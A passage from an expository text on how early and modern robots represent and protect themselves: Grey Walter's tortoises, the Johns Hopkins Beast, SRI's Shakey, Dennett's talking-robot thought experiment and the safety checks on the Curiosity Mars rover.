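When the tortoise hits an obstacle, the shell's switch connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first, which turns the amplifier into an oscillator. About once a second, the relays flip between the dark and bright states in the table, so the tortoise alternately turns hard and pushes hard until it gets free. A steep slope has the same effect because it tilts the shell. While the circuit oscillates, it can't amplify the signal from the photocell, so no lamp attracts the tortoise. The circuit oscillates once more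 after the shell swings back, which helps the tortoise get clear.

The tortoise's response to obstacles is a protective reflex that takes priority over light-seeking. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden considers Walter's ranking of behaviours equivalent to the layered control of later robots like Brooks's. Walter noticed that interrupting light-seeking often helped the tortoise reach the lamp, because the tortoise pushed obstacles aside or got round them.

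### How a weak battery changes the response to light

Walter's hutch contained a 20-watt lamp and a charger. When a tortoise's battery was fresh, the lamp's brightness made it turn away before it got inside. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, until even the hutch lamp no longer released the first relay. The tortoise then ran up to the lamp, and the charger disabled its motors until the battery was full. By then the valves were amplifying normally again, so the lamp repelled the tortoise and it left.

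Suppose that the first relay releases when brightness times the amplifier's gain passes a fixed value, and that a freshly charged tortoise turns away two feet from the lamp. If a weak battery cuts the gain to a quarter, the tortoise turns away at one foot. If the charging contacts are 18 inches from the lamp, the tortoise reaches them only when its battery is weak.

No component stores anything like "my battery is low" or compares the charge with a threshold. A weak battery and a dim lamp have the same effect on the circuit. In the same example, a fully charged tortoise would also come within a foot of a lamp a quarter as bright.

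K. H. Fletcher proposed a rival explanation in 1951, which *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) reprints. Fletcher thought a weak battery might not be able to run the steering motor, so the tortoise would fail to turn away from the hutch. The first relay would still release, but the motor wouldn't respond. In both explanations, the battery changes the behaviour by weakening a part that the behaviour depends on, and nothing measures the charge.

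This fits the definition of a drive only loosely, because the gain shrinks as the charge falls and no signal grows. But the change is graded and alters which action the machine takes, so it works like a drive. It is harder to say whether it also counts as a self-model. An engineer could estimate the charge from the gain, so the gain carries information about the battery in a weak sense, but no part of the tortoise measures the gain. The 6-volt battery that runs the motors also heats the valves, which don't work cold, while a separate 45-volt battery supplies their high voltage. If Walter's explanation is right, the charge affects the response to light only because the motors and valves share the 6-volt battery. With a second, fresh 6-volt battery for the valves and photocell, the tortoise would go on avoiding the hutch until its motors stopped.

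### What the machines did in practice

A 1950 BBC newsreel reported that Elsie ran home to its kennel whenever its batteries began to fail. Holland examined the film and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the final run to the kennel so that the path would be straight. Part of the film runs at double speed, and one tortoise's obstacle avoidance didn't work.

He found no record of a tortoise ever completing the full cycle of running down, entering the hutch, charging and leaving. Long-exposure photographs, in which a candle on Elsie's back traces its route, show it entering the hutch from both sides. This is good evidence that the lamp could guide it in, but not that the state of the battery made any difference. Walter himself wrote that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside", having used up their energy looking for light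 or struggling with obstacles. Rettschlag (2025), in *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter*, quotes the French writer Pierre de Latil, who visited on a day when Elsie's controls were too sensitive and it quickly flattened its batteries by rushing about.

The hutch lamp eventually set the hutch on fire. Its replacement had a lamp, but nobody ever fitted a new charger.

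Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, built six improved tortoises in 1951, and one turned up in 1995 after years in Walter's son's cellar. According to *Grey Walter's Festival of Britain Tortoise #6* (2015), it ran again with fresh batteries and one new capacitor. Holland's project built two replicas of it, Amy and Ninja. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* reports that neither the restored machine nor the replicas changed their behaviour when their batteries ran low, and suggests that this change probably requires fine adjustment of the relay contacts and the right background light. That is plausible, since Walter kept a spanner clipped to his own tortoise for adjusting those contacts.

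These failures aren't strong evidence against the mechanism. The old tortoise was too fragile for long experiments. The replicas have modern motors because the originals were unreliable, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. If Fletcher was right that a stalled steering motor caused the effect, the replicas' better motors might have removed it. So the design is sound in principle, but there is no good evidence that it ever kept a tortoise running.

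### The dance in front of the mirror

One evening a tortoise wandered into Walter's hall, where a mirror was leaning against the wall. In an account quoted by Rettschlag, Walter heard a squeal the tortoise had never made before, ran out expecting a serious fault, and found it jittering in front of its reflection. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes Walter as writing that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness".

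The headlamp causes the jitter. Walter added it only to indicate whether the steering motor was running, and as the table shows, it is lit whenever that motor turns. When the lamp's reflection reaches the photocell, the second relay switches on, which stops the steering and puts out the lamp. With no reflection to hold it on, the relay switches off, and the steering and the lamp start again. The cycle repeats as long as the photocell faces the mirror. Walter gave this explanation himself and admitted that the effect was an accident that critics might call a trick.

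A manuscript in the institute's archive, which Walter either wrote or approved, goes further, arguing that the dance occurs always and only in front of a mirror and is therefore "diagnostic of self-recognition". It also suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the world. But even if the dance occurred nowhere else, only an observer could use it to tell that the tortoise was facing its reflection. The tortoise has no component that registers the dance or does anything different because of it. The circuit would respond in the same way if an experimenter replaced the mirror with a torch that went on and off with the headlamp. JP-B4, the leaking robot in Anderson and Perlis's example, needed a symbol that directed its actions at itself, whereas the tortoise responds to its reflection as it would to another lamp.

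It also isn't certain what the dance looked like. A surviving photograph shows Elsie at a mirror, but Holland points out that the candle on its back was much brighter than the headlamp and didn't switch off. The track shows a regular approach and retreat, unlike the irregular path in Walter's published drawing. Holland thinks the tortoise was probably driving towards the reflected light, bumping into the glass and backing off. Boden also describes the mirror behaviour as repeated touching and withdrawal. That wouldn't need self-recognition either, only light-seeking and the touch reflex.

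### Measuring the battery: the Johns Hopkins Beast

In the early 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a machine that kept itself charged. *The Mobile Automaton* (Johns Hopkins APL, 1962) describes the first version, which felt its way along corridor walls with a probe arm. When its silver-cadmium batteries fell to a preset level, it tried to plug into the next wall socket it came to. When small switches on the arm detected the outline of the socket's cover plate, the machine stopped and pushed two prongs into the socket. If current flowed, it stayed until a meter showed enough charge. If the socket was dead, it pulled out the prongs and looked for another.

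Four sensors resting on the floor dropped if they passed over the edge of a stair, which made the machine stop, back up and turn. The control circuit combined 17 yes-or-no inputs into six outputs that determined everything the machine did. The machine once ran for 21 hours without help, recharging about 25 times from four sockets, or roughly once every 50 minutes.

Its larger successor, the Beast, behaved in more elaborate ways, giving up repetitive actions after a while and using a "panic" mode to get out of tight corners. Elizabeth Hall (1964), in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself*, reported that it had run for more than 400 hours and spent over three-quarters of that time at the sockets. A magazine reporter who watched it that year saw it leave a socket early and blunder about, apparently because its circuits overheated during charging.

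Unlike the tortoise, both machines measured their own charge and used the result to choose an action, so they had a self-model, though it needed little more than one yes-or-no fact. Their behaviour was also less like a drive than that of Walter's design, because it did not change gradually as the charge fell towards the preset level. They survived far better than the tortoises, but this cannot be attributed to the battery measurement alone, since they also had four working sockets, a way to check for current and a much more reliable way to dock.

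Tucker (2014), in *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism*, starts from Walter's tortoises but tries to make the robot's choices matter more to it, and asks whether it can become aware that its survival depends on them. In his model, the robot gives each route to a charger one weight for past successes and another for failures. In one example, an infrared signal scores 0.8 for success and 0.1 for failure, against 0.2 and 0.7 for a track on the floor, so the robot follows the signal. An "entropic circuit" compares the battery with a capacitor that acts as a countdown, and sets the robot's "mood" to normal, seeking, charging or distressed. If the robot chooses badly, it shuts down and may lose its memory.

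Tucker offers diagrams but no experimental results. The robot can't learn from the shutdown penalty if the shutdown erases its memory. If the lesson survives in permanent memory, the robot can use it after a restart, but then the shutdown was not the end of the robot. In both cases, the robot would choose a charger using its weights and power sensors, and nothing in the circuit suggests that it would be aware of what it stood to lose.

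### What a falling gain cannot do

Analysis of Walter's circuit shows that energy-seeking that works like a drive needs almost no self-representation, although the tortoises never proved this by surviving. In Ashby's terms, battery charge is an essential variable, and the tortoise has a mechanism that should push the charge back towards a safe level without any record of the limits.

Unlike the predictive grid rover, which turns back when it has just enough charge to reach the depot, the tortoise has no estimate of how far away the hutch is or how much charge the trip will take. If its battery runs low behind a sofa, it keeps scanning until the charge runs out. A lower gain probably makes this worse, because it weakens a distant lamp's effect on the photocell circuit just when the tortoise most needs to find it. The tortoise also can't tell the hutch from any other bright light, so it could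 use up its last charge pressing against a reading lamp.

The tortoise also cannot weigh one need against another. Stovold and colleagues put a robot in a hot charging area, and its controller could balance separate signals for heat and energy. In the tortoise, the loss of gain that lets it reach the charger also removes its only protection against getting too close to a hot bulb. The touch reflex overrides light-seeking whatever the state of the battery, so a tortoise pressed against an immovable table leg keeps pushing and turning even when the hutch is in plain view and its battery is nearly flat.

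## Shakey: a record of its own state and reflexes against collision

Shakey, a mobile robot from the late 1960s, backed away from an obstacle it couldn't move and updated a stored record of its own position, which its planning programs could use to find another route. Grey Walter's tortoise could only keep pushing and turning when it met a table leg. Shakey held far more information about itself than the tortoises or the Johns Hopkins machines did, but it couldn't recharge itself, and its plans contained nothing about staying in working order.

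The Artificial Intelligence Center at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972, with funding from the US Defense Department and NASA. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that Charles Rosen, who founded the center, wanted one machine that combined planning, vision, learning and language. The group finished a first version in 1969 and a much more capable one in 1971, which used largely the same vehicle but new computers and programs. This section describes the 1971 version. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main technical reports on it.

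The vehicle was a platform three feet long and two feet wide, carrying a rack of electronics with a television camera and a range-finder on top. Two stepping motors drove the wheels, and each step moved the rim 1/32 of an inch. A sensor on each motor confirmed every step before the next could begin. Counting steps therefore gave a fair estimate of the distance travelled, though it couldn't detect a wheel slipping on the floor. The computers were too big for the vehicle to carry, so they controlled it by radio.

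### From the wheels to the plan

Raphael, Duda and colleagues, in *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, the project's final report for 1971, divide the system into five levels:

1. The vehicle, its radio links and a small computer that passes on orders.
2. Low-level actions, such as ROLL, which moves the robot a given number of feet, and TURN.
3. Intermediate-level actions, such as going through a doorway or pushing a box, which combine low-level actions with checks and corrections.
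4. STRIPS, a planner that arranges intermediate-level actions in a sequence that should achieve a goal.
5. PLANEX, an executive program that carries out the plan and monitors its progress.

Each intermediate-level action is a table in which each line pairs a condition with a step. The program reads down from the top line, whose condition is usually that the goal has already been achieved. It runs the first line whose condition is true, then normally starts again from the top. If a step fails, its condition is probably still true, so the program tries it again without any special instruction. To prevent endless retries, each line can run only three times unless the programmer sets another limit. After that, the table returns control to the program that called it.

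The table doesn't report whether it succeeded, so the calling program has to check the model, a shared set of logical statements about the rooms, doors, boxes and robot. For instance, AT(BOX1,25,22) gives the position of a box in feet along two axes. The model for the 1971 experiments started with 170 such statements. The SRI group chose to have programs check the model because errors mostly occur in simple routines that can't handle them, and passing different error messages up through every level would have required a lot of extra code.

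### What the model records about the robot

Seventeen predicates (types of statement) describe the robot's own low-level state. The starting values below come from the model Raphael and colleagues list for their experiments.

| Predicate | What it records | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| AT | Position, in feet | 7, 5 |
| DAT | Probable error in position, in feet | 0.1, 0.1 |
| THETA | Heading, in degrees to the left of the y-axis | −90 |
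| DTHETA | Probable error in heading | 1 |
| WHISKERS | State of the touch sensors | 0 |
| OVRID | Which touch reflexes are switched off | 0 |
| TILT | Upward angle of the camera, in degrees | 0 |
| DTILT | Probable error in tilt | 0.7 |
| PAN | Sideways angle of the camera, in degrees | 0 |
| DPAN | Probable error in pan | 3.12 |
| IRIS | Opening of the camera lens | 1 |
| DIRIS | Probable error in the opening | 0 |
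| FOCUS | Distance at which the camera is in focus, in feet | 30 |
| DFOCUS | Probable error in focus | 0 |
| RANGE | Latest range-finder reading, in feet | 30 |
| TVMODE | Picture resolution and stereo setting | 0 |
| PICTURESTAKEN | Number of pictures taken | 0 |

Other statements place the robot in a room or next to an object, and one, JUSTBUMPED, records a recent bump. All of this counts as a self-model because the programs use it to choose actions. The symbol ROBOT also has the same function as McDermott's R, since a command to move ROBOT turns this vehicle's wheels.

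Eleven of the seventeen predicates concern the camera and range-finder. None gives the battery charge, the temperature of a motor or the condition of any part. The nearest thing to a fault report is PICTURESTAKEN, which turns negative when a malfunction such as a transmission error spoils a picture. The camera and its transmitter used so much power that the designers kept them off by default, although starting them took about ten seconds. This routine was fixed and worked the same way whether the battery was full or nearly empty.

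The record describes the robot only at rest. If a program requests AT during a roll, it gets no answer until the roll ends. A collision also ends a roll, so the program has to compare the recorded position with the target position to determine whether the robot has arrived.

### Growing error and the landmark fix

The model stores each error estimate separately from the quantity it belongs to. The programs increase the estimated error after every movement. Before actions that need an accurate position, they compare the estimated position error (DAT) with a tolerance, and if it is too large, they use the camera to measure the position again.

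The program picks a landmark, such as a door frame or the corner of a room, that should be visible from the recorded position. It points the camera where the landmark should be and takes a picture. Then it traces the dark baseboard along the foot of the wall and fits straight lines to it to find the landmark's actual position in the picture. It calculates a correction to AT and THETA from the difference between the expected and actual positions, and resets the error estimates to reflect the new measurement.

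Suppose each foot of travel adds 0.05 feet to the error in the robot's estimated position, and the tolerance is 1 foot. Starting with an error of 0.1 feet, the robot can travel 18 feet before it needs a fix. The landmark program could measure position to within 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to the landmark, so a fix from 7.5 feet away leaves an error of roughly 0.4 to 0.75 feet. The robot then needs another fix after 5 to 12 feet. A second landmark would improve accuracy because the errors are random.

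These errors matter in doorways, because the narrowest one on the map is 3.1 feet wide and leaves the robot about half a foot on each side. A heading error of 5 degrees, the limit of the landmark program's accuracy, would put the robot 1.7 feet off course after 20 feet. The robot also can't wait too long to correct its position, because the program that locates boxes works only if the robot's position relative to the walls is right to within about a foot.

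Shakey's correction of its position is the closest thing in the robot to homeostasis. The error in position grows as the robot works, and when it passes a limit, the robot acts to reduce it. Each action can set its own limit to suit the task. But the error isn't a survival variable, since a lost robot still works. Shakey corrected its position to get through doors and find boxes.

### Whiskers, push bar and overrides

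Shakey also had seven "cat whiskers" around its edges and a push bar at the front. Each whisker was a flexible coil spring, about six inches long, that triggered a small switch, and piano wire could extend its reach. According to the vehicle description that Nilsson reprints, the sensors were meant to protect the vehicle and its surroundings from damage and to provide information through touch. The designers wanted the robot to detect a solid object within its braking distance at top speed. Other sensors protected the camera, and thick rubber strips covered the protruding edges.

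The push bar distinguishes light contact from hard contact. The state of all these switches goes into a single number, WHISKERS, in which each bit stands for one condition, such as "left front whisker engaged".

Three automatic responses use these sensors. The robot doesn't move while a whisker is touching something. It stops if the push bar loses contact with the object it is pushing. If the push bar registers hard contact during a roll, the robot stops and backs away six inches; during a turn, it returns to its original heading. The robot then records in its model that it met an immovable object.

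Programs can switch off the whisker and push-bar reflexes by setting OVRID, much as operators can disable some of the checks on a Mars rover. A value of 0 leaves both reflexes on, 1 switches off the whisker reflex, 2 the push-bar reflex, and 3 both. Shakey needed this option because it had to push boxes, which it couldn't do if it always stopped on contact. The basic pushing program sets OVRID to 1 just before it rolls forward and back to 0 immediately afterwards.

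No program can disable the robot's retreat from hard contact, plausibly because no task required it to keep pushing something that wouldn't move. But the switch measures only pressure, so the robot also retreats from a heavy box that a harder push would have moved.

The whisker stop and the retreat are reflexes that protect the robot, but the push-bar stop mainly protects the task. If a box slips off the bar and the robot keeps going, the robot may not be harmed, but its record of the box's position will be wrong.

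### A push that ends in hard contact

Suppose Shakey has to push BOX1 eight feet, from (25, 22) to (33, 22), and someone has left a heavy cabinet in the way that isn't in the model. The box has a radius of 1.5 feet, and the robot's front is 1.5 feet ahead of its centre, so the robot starts at (22, 22). The pushing program, PUSH1, then works as follows:

1. It sets OVRID to 1 and orders a roll of 8 feet.
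2. After 5 feet, the box jams against the cabinet. The robot is at (27, 22), the box is at (30, 22), and the push bar registers hard contact.
3. The robot stops and backs away six inches, or 192 motor steps. AT becomes (26.5, 22), DAT increases, and WHISKERS shows hard contact.
4. PUSH1 sets OVRID back to 0 and finds the hard-contact signal. It allows for the half-foot gap that the retreat has opened up, and records the box at (30, 22).
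5. The robot backs up another two feet to free its whiskers, which takes it to (24.5, 22).

The box is still 3 feet short of its target. The main pushing program allows an error of 2 feet by default, so it can compare the two positions and detect that the push failed.

Finding out why is harder. WHISKERS shows hard contact only in the first update after the event, so the two-foot retreat in step 5 erases the record of it. PUSH1 also has no line that adds the cabinet to the model. The route planner therefore still treats the way as clear, and another attempt may well end at the same cabinet. The limit on repetition eventually sends control to a higher level, where PLANEX checks whether any part of the plan still applies. If none does, STRIPS has to make a new plan from the same model, which still lacks the cabinet. The reflex protects the robot in each collision but does not necessarily help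 it avoid the next one.

Shakey had better ways to recover when it bumped into something while moving freely. Suppose it sets out from (7, 5) towards (15, 5) and a front whisker touches something after 4 feet. The whisker reflex stops the robot near (11, 5). The program ROLL2 records the bump and backs it away, and the program above ROLL2 calls a vision routine, PICBUMPED.

If the model doesn't list the room's contents as known, PICBUMPED looks for the object and adds it to the model. If it does, PICBUMPED rules out a new object and treats AT as wrong, so it takes a landmark fix. The same touch can therefore lead the robot to correct either its record of the room or its record of itself. This makes sense as long as nobody moves the furniture. If someone puts a chair in a known room, the robot may measure its own position, find that AT was correct, and still have no chair in its model.

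### The box in front of the door

STRIPS plans using descriptions of the intermediate-level actions, each listing what must be true before the action and which statements to delete and add afterwards. To go through a door, for example, the robot must be next to the door and in one of the rooms it joins, and nothing may block the door from either side. Afterwards, STRIPS deletes the robot's old position and room and adds the new room.

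The planner first tries to prove from the model that the goal is already true. If it can't, it looks for an action that would add the missing statement, and that action's preconditions become the next goal. For example, if the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2, pushing the box through the door would achieve the goal. That requires the robot to be in room 2, so STRIPS plans for the robot to go through the door first.

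*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how PLANEX carries out such a plan. PLANEX stores the plan with variables in place of particular rooms, doors and boxes, together with the facts on which each step depends. For each step, it can then list the facts that must already be true for the plan to work from that step on, leaving out those that the remaining steps will bring about. After each action, PLANEX finds the last step in the plan whose listed facts are all true and carries it out. It can therefore repeat a step that failed or skip one that luck has made unnecessary.

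The SRI group designed an experiment to demonstrate this. The robot started in a room called RUNI, and a person typed an order to use BOX2 to block the door between two other rooms, RPDP and RCLK. BOX2 was in RCLK. STRIPS produced a five-step plan: go to the door to RMYS, go through it, go to the door from RMYS to RCLK, go through it, and push BOX2 into place.

RMYS was the "mystery room", the only one whose contents the model listed as unknown. The robot therefore took a picture through the first doorway, found the way clear and went in. The experimenters then put a box in front of the door to RCLK. Another picture showed an obstacle, which a vision program measured, named BOX3 and added to the model as blocking the door. The program also assumed that the robot could push the box, which Raphael and colleagues call perhaps optimistic.

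The next step in the plan was now impossible. PLANEX looked for other rooms and doors that would fit the same five steps and found a route through RPDP. This took the robot through the door it had to block, but from there it reached BOX2, pushed it around another box and completed the task without STRIPS having to plan again.

The 1971 report describes these results in advance, and Nilsson notes that the group later carried out the experiments and filmed them. The experiments are good evidence that the robot could recover from a blocked route, though in a simple setting with plain painted boxes, even lighting and few shadows.

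The replanning relied on the robot's record of itself, since PLANEX needed the robot's current room to choose a route. The danger of a collision played no part. The camera detected BOX3 from a distance, and the new box led to a detour because it made a precondition false. A harmless cardboard screen in the same place would have had the same effect.

### How much of this was self-preservation

The whisker stop needs hardly any self-model to protect the robot, only the state of a switch. Without any of the 170 statements in its model, the robot could no longer plan a journey, but a whisker could still stop it at a wall. The robot uses its position, heading and their error estimates mainly to reach its destination.

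They do prevent some collisions as a side effect. The route planner treats each object as a circle and draws paths around it, and an accurate position keeps the robot away from door frames. But the planner searches for the route with the fewest straight sections, to save computing and driving time, and does not favor routes that stay well clear of obstacles.

Shakey also had no standing goal of avoiding damage. People entered its goals at a teletype, and without a goal STRIPS had nothing to plan for. Derived self-preservation would at least have required the planner to predict that a breakdown could prevent the robot from finishing its task. The model had no statement for a breakdown, so STRIPS planned as if the robot would always work.

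The battery is the clearest example. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes and the battery has 20 minutes of charge left. STRIPS would produce the same plan as with a full battery, because no action has charge as a precondition, and the robot would stop halfway. People did the charging. They could wheel the batteries to a charging station in a separate small carriage, while the rest of the vehicle stood on its three remaining wheels.

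The programs could have handled charge without a new kind of design. The value of a charge predicate could have fallen with each movement, as DAT rose, and a RECHARGE action could have restored it. The hardware would have been more work, since the robot had no arm to plug itself in. The SRI group had decided in 1966 to keep the mechanics simple and concentrate on the programs, a reasonable choice for a robot in a laboratory full of people. Edward Feigenbaum, in his part of the retrospective with Kuipers and colleagues, estimates that Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

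The Johns Hopkins machine of 1962 kept itself charged without a map or any record of its position. Shakey could work out a route through several rooms and estimate the error in its own position, but it depended on people for every charge. At least in machines this simple, then, a detailed self-model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to keep itself running. Survival depends on whether the model includes the quantities that can end the robot's operation, and whether anything in the control system responds to them.

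### Dennett's talking robot

Shakey also appears in the philosophy of mind, as an example of what a machine could report about itself. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett advocated a method he called heterophenomenology, which uses people's descriptions of their experience as data for studying consciousness from the outside. According to Closer to Truth's *Dennett’s Heterophenomenology*, these reports are indispensable to the method but don't necessarily reveal what is going on inside.

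In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett describes how Shakey identified boxes by finding the boundaries between light and dark and examining the corners where they met. Visitors could watch the stages on a monitor, but the robot worked just as well with the monitor unplugged. Dennett then imagines asking a Shakey that can talk how it tells boxes from pyramids. It might describe the patterns it looks for in long strings of zeros and ones, or say that it draws lines around the shapes in its mind's eye and looks at the corners. It might also say that it doesn't know, and that some things just look like boxes.

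He argues that each answer could be true in its way, because they describe the same process in different amounts of detail. The robot's answer depends on how much of its visual processing the designers make available to its speech program. People are in a similar position, since most of us can't say how we tell the word "sun" from "shun".

One of the 1971 vision programs shows what the detailed answer might involve. To measure a box's position, the program first has to find the floor in the picture. It divides the picture into regions and gives each one a score:

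D² = (1 − A/A_max)² + (1 − R/R_max)² + (1 − B/B_max)² + ((Z − Z_min)/60)²

A is the region's area, R is its perimeter squared divided by its area, B is its brightness, and Z is the height of its lowest point in the picture. The subscripts mark the largest or smallest value among all the regions. The region with the lowest score is the floor. A region with the largest area and R, 90 per cent of the maximum brightness and the lowest position scores 0.01. A box side with 20 per cent of the largest area, half the largest R, 60 per cent of the maximum brightness and a lowest point 12 lines higher scores 1.09. A talking Shakey could recite this formula, say that the floor is the big bright area at the bottom, or say that the region just looks like the floor.

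The real Shakey couldn't give any of these answers from its record of itself, because none of the 17 predicates described how it processed pictures. It stored only the results. It could have reported its position, but a report that matched the record exactly would still have been wrong by a foot or so about where it was on the floor. So even a simple machine can report its record accurately and still be wrong about itself, which supports the view that self-reports need checking from outside.

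The example doesn't show that Shakey had experiences, or that a robot with better access to its own processing would have them. Later in the book, Dennett asks whether his thought experiments, including Shakey, might mislead readers. He replies that they are mostly meant to help people imagine new possibilities, which more systematic methods must then confirm.

His point about access also applies to the robot's protective reflexes. Suppose the designers had made Shakey say "That hurt" whenever WHISKERS showed hard contact. The phrase would carry accurate information, because it would follow a real collision and retreat. But they could have chosen "I have reached a wall" instead, and the robot would still have stopped and backed away six inches.

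## Mars rovers on the move: avoiding damage while driving and drilling

Shakey worked near people who could free it when it got stuck, but NASA's Mars rovers have nobody nearby to do that. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built and operates both Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in February 2021. Like Shakey, the rovers keep a record of their position, but they also use information about their wheels, suspension and body to predict whether a path could damage them.

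### Why nobody can steer from Earth

A radio signal takes between 8 and 21 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Rankin, Maimone and colleagues in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, and relaying it through an orbiter can take longer. Curiosity's top speed is 4.2 centimetres per second. If someone on Earth steered it by camera at that speed and reacted instantly to every picture, the rover would still travel at least 40 metres before each command arrived, and 106 metres when the signal took 21 minutes each way.

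People plan each drive in advance, usually for one Martian day, or sol. Some planners choose a general route from orbital images weeks or months ahead. Others, called rover planners, use stereo pictures from the end of the last drive to build a three-dimensional model of the ground and simulate the next drive on it. The simulation predicts how far the rover will tilt and its suspension will bend, and the planners typically set the drive's limits slightly above those values. They also draw keep-out zones around known hazards and keep-in zones that the rover must not leave.

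The planners choose how much of a drive to leave to the software. In a directed drive, Curiosity heads straight for the next waypoint. In a guarded drive, it does the same but stops if its own map shows a hazard ahead. With the autonomous navigation software, AutoNav, it can steer around the hazard. Only a third of Curiosity's drives in its first seven years used waypoints. For the rest, the planners specified every arc and turn.

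### A protected drive, step by step

When Curiosity uses all of its protective software, a drive works like this:

1. The rover takes stereo pairs of pictures with the navigation cameras on its mast and the hazard cameras on its body. The differences between the two pictures in a pair give the distance to each point on the ground.
2. The software combines these distances into a map of the surrounding terrain, 10 metres square, with cells 40 centimetres wide.
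3. It scores the terrain for hazards. On sol 677, for example, a height difference of 20 centimetres anywhere within a 2.6-metre disc made the ground impassable.
4. It evaluates a set of possible arcs and selects a safe one that brings the rover closer to its goal. A second map, 50 metres square, helps it plan around larger obstacles. If no arc is safe, the drive ends.
5. The rover turns its wheels to the right angle, locks the steering and drives. Eight times a second, the software compares the tilt, suspension angles and other readings with their limits.
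6. After about a metre, the rover takes another stereo pair and finds the same pebbles and edges in the old and new pictures. Their apparent movement shows how far the rover has really travelled. This method, called visual odometry, corrects the recorded position and measures slip.

The checks during motion are protective reflexes, while the choice of arc serves a predictive standing goal.

Safety checks slow a rover down. At top speed, Curiosity covers a metre in 24 seconds, but visual odometry takes another 47 seconds on average, so the rover seldom runs it together with hazard mapping. Perseverance has a second computer that processes stereo images in milliseconds, so it can analyse the terrain while it drives.

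### Calculating slip

A wheel that spins in sand covers less ground than its rotation suggests, and it can dig itself in. In 2005, Opportunity, an earlier rover, sank into a sand ripple while its wheels kept turning through about 45 metres of commanded driving, and the team needed five weeks to free it. Its twin, Spirit, got stuck in 2009 and never got free. Since Opportunity's accident, JPL has relied on visual odometry to keep rovers from getting stuck this way.

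Curiosity's software calculates wheel slip as

slip = Σd / ΣL

where d is the distance between a wheel's measured position and where it would be without slip, and L is the length of the path the wheel has driven. Both sums cover all six wheels. The default limits stop the rover if slip exceeds 60 per cent once or 40 per cent twice in a row.

Suppose Curiosity's wheels turn far enough to carry it 1 metre up a sandy slope, but it moves only 55 centimetres. Each of its six wheels is 45 centimetres short, so the slip is 45 per cent, and the rover carries on. If it moves 58 centimetres on the next metre, the slip is 42 per cent and it stops, because this is the second reading in a row above 40. If it moves 70 centimetres instead, the slip is 30 per cent and the count of high readings resets. If it moves only 35 centimetres, the slip is 65 per cent and it stops at once. Sideways sliding counts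 too, because slip is calculated from the distance between the actual and expected positions in any direction.

Visual odometry worked on 99.55 per cent of attempts in the first seven years. The failures often happened on bare sand, which has few features to track and is also where a rover is likely to slip. Planners can set how many failures they will accept on a drive.

When operators want the rover to drive faster, they can have it check its slip only once every 20 metres, over a 40-centimetre step. They chose 20 metres based on how deep they were willing to let the wheels sink if the rover got stuck just after a check.

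### What stops a drive

Slip is one of many conditions that can end a drive. The table shows Rankin and colleagues' figures for how often each kind of mobility check stopped a Curiosity drive or kept one from starting during the rover's first seven years.

| Condition | Usual limit | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension angle | 17° where the middle and rear wheels join, 7° between the left and right sides | 13 |
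| Wheel slip | 60% once, 40% twice in a row | 11 |
| Stalled motor or excessive current | For a steering motor, 2.5 amps for 2 seconds | 8 |
| No safe path, or an obstacle too close | Depends on the terrain map | 8 |
| Failures of visual odometry | Set for each drive | 5 |
| Heading | Set for each part of a drive | 4 |
| Tilt | 30°, usually lowered for the drive | 3 |
| Forward or backward pitch | Normally off, 15° when on | 2 |
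| Forbidden zone | Boundaries drawn by planners | 2 |
| Time-outs, too little progress, or an earlier failed drive | Varies | 7 |

When a rover detects an error, it nearly always stops. Later driving commands fail without moving the wheels until the error is cleared, usually by people on Earth. Stopping is much simpler than what McDermott's robot had to do, which was to find a way out of a room with a bomb in it. It works because a parked rover is normally safe, and its brakes keep it from rolling downhill.

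In seven years, Curiosity attempted 738 drives and completed 622. The other 116 stopped early or never started, though not always because the rover was in danger. The mobility checks in the table account for 63 of them. Another 26 reached the stop time the planners had set, as expected. In 14 more, the robotic arm was not stowed. Most of the remaining 13 involved electrical shorts in the power source or instruments that were not ready for driving. The planners also prepared 16 drives that Curiosity never attempted, three of them because it was in safe mode, a reduced state in which it waits for instructions.

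Curiosity still covered 91.7 per cent of the planned distance. Rankin and colleagues call the 8.3 per cent shortfall an acceptable trade-off for preserving the wheels, motors and suspension. That seems reasonable, since the rover had passed its design goal of 20 kilometres and was still driving. But we can't tell how many of the 63 stops prevented damage, because we don't know what would have happened if the rover had kept going.

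### Limits that are too tight or too loose

A tilt limit can stop a rover when a drive isn't going as predicted, even if the rover is in no danger of tipping over. On sol 472, Curiosity stopped at a tilt of 12.3 degrees because the planners had set the limit at 12. It can tilt to 45 degrees without tipping over, but the simulation had predicted at most 8. The extra tilt meant that the rover had drifted off course or that the ground was different from the model, and either would make the rest of the plan less reliable.

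Other stops were unnecessary, or at least came from mistakes. On sol 1689, the rover stopped because the planners had set the heading limits incorrectly. Five drives failed to start because of electrical shorts in the power source, and the team then changed the response to "ignore" for the driving and steering motors.

Loosening a slip limit can also fail to get a rover moving. On sol 2086, Curiosity stopped on a steep slope with 64.8 per cent slip and a rock under one wheel. For the next drive, the team raised the limit for a single slip reading to 90 per cent. Slip reached 98.7 per cent, the rover made no progress, and a wheel dragged a rock backwards. Two sols later, the rover backed up a metre and took another route.

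On sol 709, Curiosity was driving in deep sand with the slip limit again at 90 per cent. Slip grew from 45 to 77.5 per cent over seven steps before a different check stopped the rover, one designed to catch it driving back and forth without getting anywhere. Overlapping checks can therefore make up for one loose limit. The team tried again on the next sol, though, and Curiosity drove its wheels for more than 17 metres but moved less than 8, and the wheels sank about 9 centimetres.

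### The self-model behind the checks

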